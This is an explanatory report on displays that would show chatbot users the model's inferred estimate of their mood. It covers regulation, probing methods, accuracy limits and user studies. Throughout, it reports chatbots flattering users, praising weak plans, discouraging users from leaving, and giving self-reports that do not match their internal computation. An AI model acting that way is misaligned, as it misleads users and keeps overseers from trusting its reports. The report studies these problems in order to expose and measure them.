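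Users are the best authority on what they want, but less so on what they feel. Someone who is furious may insist that they are calm, and a chatbot that defers too easily would accept that correction. A chatbot that tries too hard to satisfy a request for bluntness might invent faults in a good plan. Asking for accuracy would be safer than asking for harshness, although it's a less natural thing to type into a box about one's mood.

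### Pressure on the company

Both of the previous routes help only the people who use the display. Pressure on the company could help everyone, because a change to the chatbot also reaches users who have never opened the display, so this route doesn't need many people to look. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has ten million users and one in 100,000 studies the display closely enough to document a pattern of flattery. The display would directly protect a negligible share of users, but 100 people would have evidence, and a journalist needs only a few of them.

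This kind of scrutiny already happens without displays. In November 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations published an investigation of chatbots' emotional language. Nicolaus (2026) reported in *KI-Chatbots*, for the newsroom Correctiv, that the investigation found ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI had told a 13-year-old they were sad to read the child's message. The investigators could see this because it was in the replies, as was the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

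These cases suggest that public exposure can push a company to change its behavior. A display would add evidence of what the chatbot had inferred about the user when it wrote a reply. If a tester submitted the same plan in two different moods and got different verdicts, the company could blame small differences in wording. That explanation would be harder to defend if the company's own display had registered the change of mood each time, although this still wouldn't prove that the mood caused the verdict.

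Saved readings could also matter in court. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *我们还是理性人吗* ("Are We Still Rational Agents?"), discuss suicides by underage users and US lawsuits over companion chatbots, including Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI. Beyond the transcript of what a vulnerable user told a chatbot, a saved reading could show whether the system had detected their distress, which bears on what the company could have known.

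Exposure might work even before anyone outside the company complains. If OpenAI's uneasy expert testers had seen praise increase whenever users seemed low, they could have reported something more specific.

A simple model of deterrence shows what this route depends on. A company has a financial reason to change its chatbot if

p × L > G

where G is what it gains from the flattery, L is what it would lose if outsiders established the practice, and p is the probability that they do. A display mostly raises p. If L is small, because users don't mind and no law applies, then even certain exposure may change nothing. Part of L comes from lost customers and bad publicity, and the rest depends on the law.

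### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main rules on emotion and chatbots in the European Union, China and California don't require companies to show users a chatbot's estimate of their mood. Some require a chatbot to detect certain emotions, and others require companies to disclose certain facts, but the rules rarely require companies to disclose the emotions a chatbot detects.

**The EU's emotion-recognition notice.** The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use an "emotion recognition system" to inform the people exposed to it. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but did not delay the notice. The law firm VdA says the amendments did postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

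People would learn much less from the notice than from a mood display. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), organisations must tell people that the system is operating, but the Act doesn't oblige them to explain why they use it. One of their examples is a pop-up before a computer game, which warns players that the game records their face and captures their emotions. Players wouldn't learn from the pop-up whether the game had classified them as bored.

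Typed conversations appear to fall outside the duty. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or vocal characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* classify inferring emotion from the way someone types as biometric, but not analysing the sentiment of written text. These guidelines address a separate ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, but they apply the same definition. So a chatbot probably needs no notice to infer discouragement from a user's words, but may need one to infer it from a trembling voice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that the guidelines don't distinguish mood from emotion, which leaves it unclear whether the workplace and school ban covers mood detection.

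For voice chatbots, the definition could discourage the display that supporters want. A company can argue that a mood estimate in a model's activations is a by-product of training, not the system's purpose, but that argument becomes difficult once the company builds a feature to show the estimate. If the estimate draws on the user's voice, a mood display could turn an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk system. The Act would forbid it at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. A cautious company might therefore choose not to check whether its model estimates users' moods.

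**The EU's ban on manipulation.** The AI Act also prohibits some manipulative AI, whether or not it uses biometric data. The ban applies only when four conditions all hold:

1. A company has put the system on the market or into use, or someone is using it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
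4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Praise for a weak business plan could meet these conditions if it led someone to sink their savings into the business. Most flattery would not meet the condition on harm, and the Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly. The guidelines are stricter on intent, because they cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone wanting it, whether from training data or because manipulation earns approval from human raters. But they exempt "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

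In the deterrence formula, L can be very large here, since fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, but the difficulty is p, because a complainant has to show that the technique influenced the decision and that the decision led to the harm. Saved mood readings might help show that the technique influenced the decision.

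In its guidelines, the Commission follows the Act's preamble in noting that people may be unable to resist a manipulative influence even when they are aware of it. A company therefore couldn't escape the ban simply by switching on a mood display. The Commission does regard visible labels on chatbots and deepfakes as a way to reduce deception. But users who learn that a chatbot has classed them as sad still have to judge whether its advice is good, whereas a deepfake label answers the main question about a video, which is whether it is real.

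**Access to inferences under the GDPR.** The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to request the personal data that an organisation holds about them. It is less certain whether this right covers what the organisation has inferred. According to *Tell me something new*, a legal analysis of this question, people are unlikely to learn much from using the right if it excludes inferences, but including them makes the right hard to delimit and may soon bring it into conflict with trade secrets and other people's privacy.

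For chatbots, much probably depends on whether the company stores the inference. A saved note that a user "often needs reassurance" looks like ordinary personal data, but a pattern of activations that lasts a fraction of a second is much harder to classify. Even if a user's request for the data succeeded, the answer would come too late to affect the conversation, since companies normally have a month to respond.

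The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice examined this right in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), in which a customer couldn't get a mobile phone contract after failing an automated credit check. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the right requires an explanation of the procedure and principles, not disclosure of the algorithm. That would suit a mood display, because users need to know how a reading affects replies far more than they need the model's weights. But Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the relevant article covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a chatbot's decision to leave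 out a criticism would rarely qualify.

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional influence itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), which took effect on 15 July, apply to services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, or make controlling users' psychology a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the exchange without prolonging it, which would rule out the attempts to keep users from leaving that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

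The measures also require providers to read users' emotions, a duty that China's state news agency summarised as detecting emotional distress (Xinhua, 2026). A provider that finds a user in an extreme emotional state must promptly generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is at risk, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules don't require the provider to tell users it has classified them as distressed or that the next reply is meant to calm them. So Chinese law requires a form of mood management that can be covert, though most people would accept its purpose.

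Providers must also watch for signs of excessive dependence and show a conspicuous reminder, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. This is the measures' closest requirement to a mood display because an inference about the user triggers something the user can see, though the reminder doesn't have to reveal the inference.

The user with the business plan might get no protection from any of this. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The law firm puts the fines for serious violations at about $1,500 to $15,000, rising to about $30,000 where someone's life or health suffers. A large company could ignore those fines more easily than the authorities' power to order the service to stop,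 or the duty of app stores to act against apps that break the rules.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must also maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. The chatbot has to detect such thoughts for the protocol to work. The law also lets people sue over violations that injure them.

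These duties do not cover everyday flattery. Xin (2026) compares China's draft measures with the laws of California and New York in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"). In Xin's account, the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot, and the law intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide and self-harm.

| Rule | Must the system detect emotion? | What must companies tell users? |
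|---|---|---|
| EU emotion-recognition notice | No | That the system operates, if it uses biometric data |
| EU ban on manipulation | No | Nothing about mood |
| GDPR | No | Their personal data on request, which may or may not include inferred moods |
| China's interim measures | Yes, for extreme emotion and signs of dependence | That they are talking to an AI, with reminders |
| California's SB 243 | In effect yes, for suicidal thoughts | That the chatbot is artificial, if they might think otherwise |

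The rules that require detection weaken the objection that companies have no mood reading to show users. A company that must recognise extreme distress already has a system that classifies users' emotions, at least roughly. But a detector built for emergencies may be useless for milder states such as discouragement, which are more likely to prompt flattery.

### Who designs the display

Unless there are legal limits, the company that profits from keeping users engaged will also decide how the display looks. Without showing a false reading, it could bury the display in a settings menu or show it only when the model is almost certain. It could also show "discouraged" but omit "seeking reassurance", even though the assumption about what the user wants may explain more of the flattery.

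Viégas and Wattenberg cited Google's "Why This Ad" feature as evidence that companies can usefully show people what a system infers about them, though they noted that such explanations are generally available only on request, not in real time. Google introduced the feature more than a decade ago and still sells targeted advertising, so a company can evidently disclose some of its inferences without giving up the business built on them.

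Displaying the reading could become part of a chatbot's appeal. People like to feel understood, and a companion app might use its reading to seem attentive by saying, "I can tell today was hard." Users' corrections would also help the company, which would learn what they were really feeling and could make its next estimate more accurate. China's measures limit this by requiring separate consent before providers train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

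Some commercial incentives discourage flattery. A business that pays for a chatbot to review contracts or budgets loses money when the chatbot withholds bad news, and a company selling to such customers could use a display to prove that the chatbot's verdicts don't change with the reader's mood. But displays would appeal most to the companies with the least to hide. If they were voluntary, the apps that rely most on emotional attachment would probably not have them.

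Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that chatbot providers could send out data about the model's internal state through an API, an interface that other software can connect to, and let other developers decide how to present it. This would give the company less control over the design. A consumer organisation could then build a display with blunter labels than the company would choose. The company would still control which readings it sent, so someone with access to the model itself would have to check them.

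## What should the display show, and how accurate would it be?

Anyone checking a mood reading has to know how it was produced. A developer can ask the chatbot what mood it thinks the user is in, or train a probe to read this from the chatbot's activations. Asking takes little effort and works even on a chatbot whose activations outsiders can't see. A probe needs access to the activations and can detect only the moods its developers chose to include.

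### Asking compared with probing

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) compared both methods on the same messages. Its dataset contained about 400,000 short, Reddit-style texts, each labelled with one of six emotions or as neutral. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the right label 51% of the time when asked, while a probe on its activations was right 72% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, which is about thirteen times larger, the figures were 79% and 81%. The probe's advantage almost disappeared in the larger model, at least for emotions that people express in a single message.

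These percentages measure agreement with another language model, Qwen3-32B, which supplied the labels. Some of its labels are odd. In one of the paper's examples, it labeled "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as sadness.

A chatbot's answer may also fail to describe the computation behind its reply. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models and asked each one whether its computation had changed. Ferrara also asked the same questions without altering the activations, as a comparison. The models' answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance, yet a linear probe reading the activations of two of the models detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

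A model can infer a user's mood from the conversation, so the mood is easier to report than an artificial change to the model's activations. But a user who asks "did you go easy on me because I sounded upset?" is asking about the model's computation, and Ferrara's result is a reason to distrust the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in forecasting models. Probes recovered well-calibrated confidence that the models' stated probabilities distorted, and detected the influence of evidence that the models' written reasoning never mentioned.

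Asking a model for a rating can also change what the rating is supposed to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own states, such as wellbeing and interest, during conversations. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, a probe reading taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 2.0% for a reading taken before it. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the probe readings as much as a question about feelings did. The study was of the models' own states rather than their readings of users' moods, so it only suggests that mood displays might have the same problem.

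Cheng and colleagues found that when they asked models to state their assumptions about the user before replying, the replies sometimes became more sycophantic. A display that worked this way could add to the flattery it was meant to expose. The developer could instead ask for the assumptions in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the request wouldn't affect the reply. But the stated assumptions would then come from a computation that had no part in producing the reply.

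Probes don't interrupt the conversation, but they can get high scores from the wording of a message alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the text already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the full input:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ten-emotion probe of Bollepally and colleagues scored 63.6%, against a floor of 54.6%. With a ceiling of 100%, U is 9.0/45.4, or about 0.20, meaning the probe recovered about a fifth of what the words left unexplained. The true share is probably higher, because nobody could name every emotion correctly from a short description, and a lower ceiling raises U.

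Garg ran the same check on the probes behind the TalkTuner prototype and found that a classifier using only short sequences from the text did about as well. The accuracy of TalkTuner's readings therefore can't establish whether the model itself contains an estimate of the user, though the readings could still be right about users.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the examples it learned from. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts to which they had added explicit cues about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. So a probe that learned from sentences like "I feel discouraged today" might miss discouragement in a user who only mentions that a friend's criticism stung.

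For the natural conversations, the "right answer" was whatever the model chose when asked multiple-choice questions about the user, so the better probes inherit any faults in that method. Holmov and colleagues also decoded the models' average user, who came out as male, European, middle-income and emotionally neutral, mostly with low confidence. If a mood display works similarly, "neutral" could mean that the model has found hardly any evidence of a mood, rather than that it has found the user to be calm.

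### What models assume people want

Cheng and colleagues used both methods to test whether sycophancy comes from mistaken assumptions about what users are looking for. In the open-ended version, they took 500 messages from each of six datasets and recorded models' top three guesses about the writers. Three of the datasets contained personal dilemmas on which earlier research had found models socially sycophantic, meaning too ready to affirm people and their actions. One of these three came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and it included only posts by people who had behaved badly.

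"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' assumptions about the personal dilemmas. It appeared in 12% to 16% of responses, averaged across models, and in 28% of GPT-4o's responses to the Reddit posts. "Creative writing" was the most common phrase in the assumptions about a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

To test the models' assumptions, the researchers showed people a message with a model's first, fifth and tenth most probable descriptions of the message's author. People picked the best description and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The chosen descriptions averaged 4.3 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini and Llama-70B. People chose the top-ranked description more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, but the difference was statistically reliable only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The task was hard because all three options were plausible.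 The results suggest that the models are much better at producing believable descriptions than at ranking them.

In the structured version, models scored nine fixed assumptions from 0 to 1, including whether the user wants emotional support, validation, information or objectivity, and whether the user is right. Three annotators scored 90 messages on the same assumptions. The researchers measured agreement by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a message that annotators rated high than to one they rated low. Guessing gives 0.5. The largest models reached about 0.72 overall, but they were much better at recognising when a user wanted emotional support (0.90 to 0.92) than when a user wanted objectivity (0.60 to 0.69).

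The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. The probes distinguished high scores from low ones well, with average AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85 in the larger model. In many cases the scores came from a different model, such as Gemini, so the probes found information in Llama's activations that matched Gemini's assumptions. Such probes are useful for steering, but they are an indirect way to learn what Llama assumes.

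To test whether the assumptions affect replies, the researchers used steering to strengthen or weaken each assumption. They then had a language model rate the replies on three forms of social sycophancy: emotional validation, hedging, and acceptance of the user's premises. Each assumption had seven probes, which differed in which model supplied the scores and which model the researchers steered.

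| Assumption strengthened | Emotional validation | Hedging | Acceptance of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants emotional support | Rose with all seven probes | Rose with all seven | No reliable change |
| User wants information | Fell with all seven | Mixed | Fell with six |
| User is right | Mixed | Mostly no reliable change | Rose with three |
| User wants objectivity | No reliable change | Rose with six | No reliable change |

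The table shows how consistent the effects were, not how large, and the effect on premises was small. The researchers had expected a model steered to assume the user wants objectivity to be less sycophantic, but it hedged more. They suggest that less objective replies may be more opinionated and so more direct.

Steering on the model's assumptions about the user barely lowered an automated rater's scores for overall reply quality, whereas steering directly on sycophancy cut them by more than half in the worst case. Steering on assumptions had weak and inconsistent effects on factual questions, perhaps because changing an assumption about the user can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

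Finally, Cheng and colleagues argue that models wrongly assume people want validation because the models were trained on conversations between humans. They gave participants questions phrased to invite reassurance. When participants judged what the person asking was seeking, 94% of their answers were validation or emotional support. When other participants imagined asking an AI the same questions and said what they would expect, the share was 58%. For the Reddit posts, the shares were 68% and 54%.

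The two groups answered different questions, one about what somebody was seeking and the other about what they would expect. Some people may want comfort but expect facts from an AI because they doubt that it can comfort them. A second task, with more closely matched wording, asked people to infer the intent behind either a message or a message to an AI, and they again associated AI more with information and practical help. But more than half the answers about AI in the first task were validation or emotional support, so a chatbot that assumed nobody wanted reassurance would be wrong about many people.

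### "You seem sad" or "assumes you want reassurance"

These results favour showing what the chatbot assumes the user wants. A user who reads "you seem sad" still has to connect the sadness with the praise, while "assumes you want reassurance" leaves much less to work out. This assumption is also the part of the reading that users can correct most reliably. The word "assumes" makes clear that the label is the chatbot's guess.

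All nine assumptions that Cheng and colleagues studied concern what the user wants, knows or has got right. None is a plain feeling such as sadness, so nobody has directly compared the two kinds of label, and the case remains incomplete. Feelings can matter too, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more mistakes with users who said they were sad.

The label "assumes you want reassurance" may also miss the most harmful part of flattery, which is accepting flawed premises. When researchers strengthened the assumption that users wanted emotional support, replies became more comforting and less direct but did not reliably accept more flawed premises. The assumption that users wanted information had a more consistent effect on whether replies accepted such premises. For the business plan, a low score on "wants information" could therefore be a better warning than a high score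 on "wants reassurance". A label such as "assumes you want comfort more than information" would include both and show the user what to ask for instead.

Instead of reporting the user's mood, a display could warn that a reply looks sycophantic, but a detector trained on one kind of sycophancy may miss another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model gave in to a user's false claim, and others to detect when it dropped a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. In a Gemma model, each probe worked fairly well on the other kind of sycophancy. In a Llama model, the probe for false claims fell from an AUC of 0.91 to 0.61 when tested on opinions, and the probe for opinions fell from 0.92 to 0.70 on false claims. Probes trained on both kinds detected both, but a developer would have to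 know in advance which kinds to include, and neither probe's training included praise for a weak business plan.

### Rare moods and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alert, if the mood it looks for is rare. Suppose that 5% of conversations involve real distress. A detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the distressed users, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly stays silent for 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 conversations, 50 involve distress and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the remaining 950. The share of alerts that are right is

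45 / (45 + 95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

About two alerts in three would tell someone who isn't distressed that they are.

If the display were always on, these mistakes would add up for each user. Someone who had twenty conversations without any distress would have an 88% chance of at least one false alert, if the errors were independent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Many people would then learn from experience that the display is unreliable, and might ignore it when it was right.

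The developer could raise the detector's threshold for an alert. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity fell to 60%, about 76% of alerts would be right, but the display would miss 20 of the 50 distressed users instead of 5. The developer could also show the display only in conversations where the mood is common. Among people describing a quarrel with a partner, perhaps half want reassurance, so 90% of alerts at the original threshold would be right. The chatbot would first have to recognise such conversations, and it would make some errors in doing so.

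Showing a percentage doesn't avoid the problem, because a probe's percentages depend on how common the mood was in its training examples. In the toy calculation at the start, the probe gave an 88% chance that the user was discouraged, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. If half of its training conversations involved discouraged users but only 5% of real ones do, the corrected odds are 7.4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.39 to 1, which is a 28% chance. A display that read "discouraged, 88%" would greatly overstate the chance that the user was discouraged.

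Researchers often balance their test data across emotions. Zhang and Zhong tested their probes on equal numbers of texts for every emotion, so fear made up a seventh of the test. Fewer than 3% of the unaltered Reddit comments they had collected were labeled as fear. A developer therefore can't tell from their accuracy figures how often a display that read "afraid" would be right.

### Wrong about the user, or wrong about the model

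The false alarms above are misreadings of the user, in which the display shows distress the user doesn't feel. A display can also misreport the model by showing a different mood estimate from the one shaping the reply. This is a separate error, and usually the worse one when the goal is to expose flattery.

Suppose the user with the business plan wants blunt criticism, but the chatbot wrongly infers that they want comfort and so praises the plan. A display that reads "seeking reassurance" would be wrong about the user but would correctly explain the praise. The display would be most useful in this situation, because the user could see the mistake and correct it.

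Suppose the company tries to make the display more accurate by training its probe on what users say about themselves. The probe might learn to detect that this user wants criticism, even though the part of the model that writes the reply still treats them as wanting comfort. The display would then correctly show "wants honest criticism" above a paragraph of undeserved praise, and the label would make the praise more convincing. Holmov and colleagues avoid this by designing their probes to detect how the model represents the user, whether or not that representation is accurate.

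The two errors also need different tests. A researcher can check for misreading by asking users what they felt and wanted. The annotators in the study by Cheng and colleagues judged strangers' messages, so their agreement with a model shows only that its guesses seem reasonable to outsiders.

To check for misreporting, a researcher has to steer the model's internal estimate and see whether the display and the reply both change to match. Cheng and colleagues did part of this by steering models and then asking them again for their assumptions. The stated assumptions moved in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in the larger Llama model and 15 of 36 in the smaller one. A display that relied on asking could therefore miss many such changes. The researchers also caution that their steering directions might capture language features that merely accompany an assumption, so even successful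 steering doesn't prove what the model normally uses.

A display can be wrong because it takes its reading too early. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In one conversation, a user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks an exam question about tectonic plates and suggests a wrong answer involving tidal waves. The model at first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Then it wrote a sentence that cited the destroyed village as a reason to lean towards tidal waves, and the wrong answer became the more likely one.

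Duszenko located such sentences by having the model continue many times from just before and just after each one and comparing how often it reached the right answer. Probes could distinguish sentences that committed a model to the user's error from those that committed it to the right answer, with 74% to 85% accuracy after adjusting for how common each kind was. In all four models, the sycophancy built up during the reasoning rather than being settled by the user's message, so a display that read the activations only once, before the reply began, could miss it. The timing probably varies with the task, since *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that a forecasting model's forecast was largely settled before it started to reason. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting signal of mood, so a display would probably need several readings per reply.

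A displayed reading can accurately reflect both the user's mood and the model's estimate of it without revealing the chatbot's motive. The same label would appear whether the chatbot softened its criticism or left it out.

A tester could find that difference by steering the estimate up and down while keeping the plan fixed, and noting when the criticism disappears. This would show how the estimate changes the reply, but not why the company's training produced that effect. Two chatbots might both put criticism last, one because discouraged people absorb it better that way and the other because opening with praise keeps them in the conversation. To tell the two apart, someone would have to see what the company rewarded during training and which results it checked before release.

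## What happened when people were shown a chatbot's internals?

In three experiments, researchers showed ordinary users readings from a language model's activations. People liked the displays, and in the largest experiment a display made their judgements of the chatbot's character modestly more accurate. One display showed guesses about users' demographics, and the other two showed traits of the chatbot. No display showed users an estimate of their mood, and no experiment tested whether users became harder to flatter or manipulate.

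### Seeing the chatbot's guesses about you

TalkTuner, the prototype from Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory, shows users what a chatbot infers about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model now long out of date, and describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They had no real conversations labelled with these traits, so they generated 13,900 by having language models play users of each type.

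The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on these conversations. The reading probes supply the numbers on the screen. To get a reading, the system adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and takes the activations at the end of it. The control probes, which let users change the chatbot's assumptions, use the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the reply starts.

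On conversations held back from training, the reading probes were slightly more accurate (94% to 98%, against 91% to 96%), but the control probes were better for steering. In one test, the researchers steered the model to treat the user as, for example, a man and then as a woman. They asked it the same question each time and had GPT-4 judge which answer was meant for which user. GPT-4 got 93% to 100% of the pairs right with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes. The probes that read mood most accurately might likewise not be the best for steering replies.

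Steering could change the factual claims in an answer as well as its tone. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then tried three interfaces: an ordinary chat window, one with the display, and one with the display plus controls for changing a guess and getting a new answer. They thought aloud while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the display's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. The researchers couldn't check its guesses about socioeconomic status because they hadn't asked participants about it.

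The 78% is weak evidence that the chatbot could infer people's age, education and gender from a short conversation, even though it had no information about whom the researchers had recruited. All 19 participants were adults with college degrees, and 11 were women. A display that always read "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming that neither of the two participants over 35 was older than 64.

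The guesses were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, averaged over all turns, including early ones when there was little information to base a guess on. With so few people, a handful of unusual conversations could account for much of that gap.

Some of the wrong guesses were useful because they explained the chatbot's advice. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this.

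Nearly half the participants found biased answers, often by changing one of the chatbot's guesses about them and comparing the results. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after he set his socioeconomic status towards low. A woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. If a mood display had similar controls, the user with the business plan could change the mood reading and see whether the verdict changed, and would learn more from that than from the label alone.

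Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's model of them (6.11 out of 7 on average), although five described its inferences as uncomfortable. They filled in questionnaires only after using the ordinary chat window and after using the version with controls, so we don't know how they would have rated a display they couldn't change. Sixteen of the 19 were students or researchers, and all used the display in front of a research team that had asked for their opinions, so the study can't show how often people would look at it at home.

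Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its guesses about them. Accuracy would be a poor reason to trust a chatbot that displays its reading of a user's mood, because it can be right that someone is discouraged and still praise a bad plan.

### Predicting a chatbot's character

*Neural Transparency* tested a display on people who were designing a chatbot. Eighty people wrote an emotional support companion's system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's character. They predicted how strongly the companion would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy. Then 42 saw a circular chart of trait scores that the researchers had computed from the activations of a small Llama model, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

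Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the activations indicated.

Participants could still tell fairly well which prompts would produce more empathy, with a correlation of 0.68 between their predictions and the scores. Their predictions differed from the scores in level, but that difference depends on the scale. A score of 100% meant the most extreme result the researchers could get from prompts written for the purpose, whereas participants decided for themselves what a top rating meant. Some of the 15 traits are also opposites, so anyone who expected too much honesty and too little sycophancy arguably made one mistake, not two.

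The scores were more accurate for some traits than others. The researchers checked them against prompts written to produce each trait at five levels. The intended level explained only a little over half of the variation in scores for sycophancy, and about a third for hallucination (making things up).

The chart made no measurable difference to what people did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 for the others, and the two groups ended up with similar chatbots. Yet those who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, so users' approval is a poor guide to whether a display changes behaviour. The task may have been too easy, since both groups were already happy with their chatbots. One participant, who had explicitly asked for honesty, did get the kind of warning the display is meant to give. The chart showed that the chatbot wasn't prioritising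 honesty, and the chatbot then gave the participant false information.

The paper also reports that the chart increased trust. Trust averaged 5.60 out of 7 at the end for people who had seen the chart and 5.13 for the rest. To compare such gaps across studies, researchers often use an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / typical spread within the groups

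The spread is the standard deviation, which was about 1 point here, so a gap of about half a point gives a d of about 0.5 (0.46 before rounding). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

But the group that saw the chart had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ reliably between the groups. The chart may have raised trust, but the groups may also have differed slightly from the start.

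The null results also don't prove that the chart was useless. With about 40 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its size (d) was about 0.63 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest change in how people revised their prompts.

### Following the traits through a conversation

The same three researchers next tested a display that updates as the conversation goes on. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, measured six traits in a larger Llama model: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. Each trait has a direction v. Like Claude's emotion vectors, it is a difference between two averages, here for replies that showed the trait and replies that showed its opposite. The score is

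s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the list of activations at the end of the user's latest message, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The formula measures how far the activations extend in the trait's direction, as a multiple of v's length. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 (for example, fully honest) to 1 (fully sycophantic). The score is ready before the reply begins, so the display can update without delaying the conversation much.

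In the experiment, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bolder chatbot willing to role-play. Nobody saw a display during the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a static chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and 80 to a live chart. The live chart updated after every message, plotted each trait's history and flagged the biggest change.

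Participants read the chatbot's instructions and rated its six traits before each conversation, then rated them again afterwards. The researchers measured calibration, meaning how closely these ratings matched the scores:

error = √( average over the six traits of (rating − score)² )

Someone who was off by 0.5 on every trait would have an error of 0.5. Squaring makes large misses count for more.

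People's estimates of the chatbot's scores got worse after the first conversation, which had no display. Their average error, measured against the chatbot's starting scores, rose from 0.57 to 0.63 with the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 with the role-player. Talking to a chatbot for ten minutes evidently doesn't teach people to estimate its scores.

For the second conversation, the researchers subtracted the error without a display from the error with one, so a negative d means the display reduced error.

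| Comparison | When people rated the chatbot | Scores used as the standard | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either display against none | Before chatting | From the instructions alone | −0.49 |
| Either display against none | After chatting | Average over the conversation | −0.36 |
| Either display against none | After chatting | At the end of the conversation | −0.35 |
| Live display against static | After chatting | Average over the conversation | −0.32 |

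The researchers used the average over the conversation as the main standard because participants were rating the whole conversation. A d of −0.36 is a modest improvement. If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than one without a display about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The displays mainly helped people talking to the role-player, whose traits shifted more. The live display beat the static one only when the researchers measured error against the conversation average, not against the starting or final scores.

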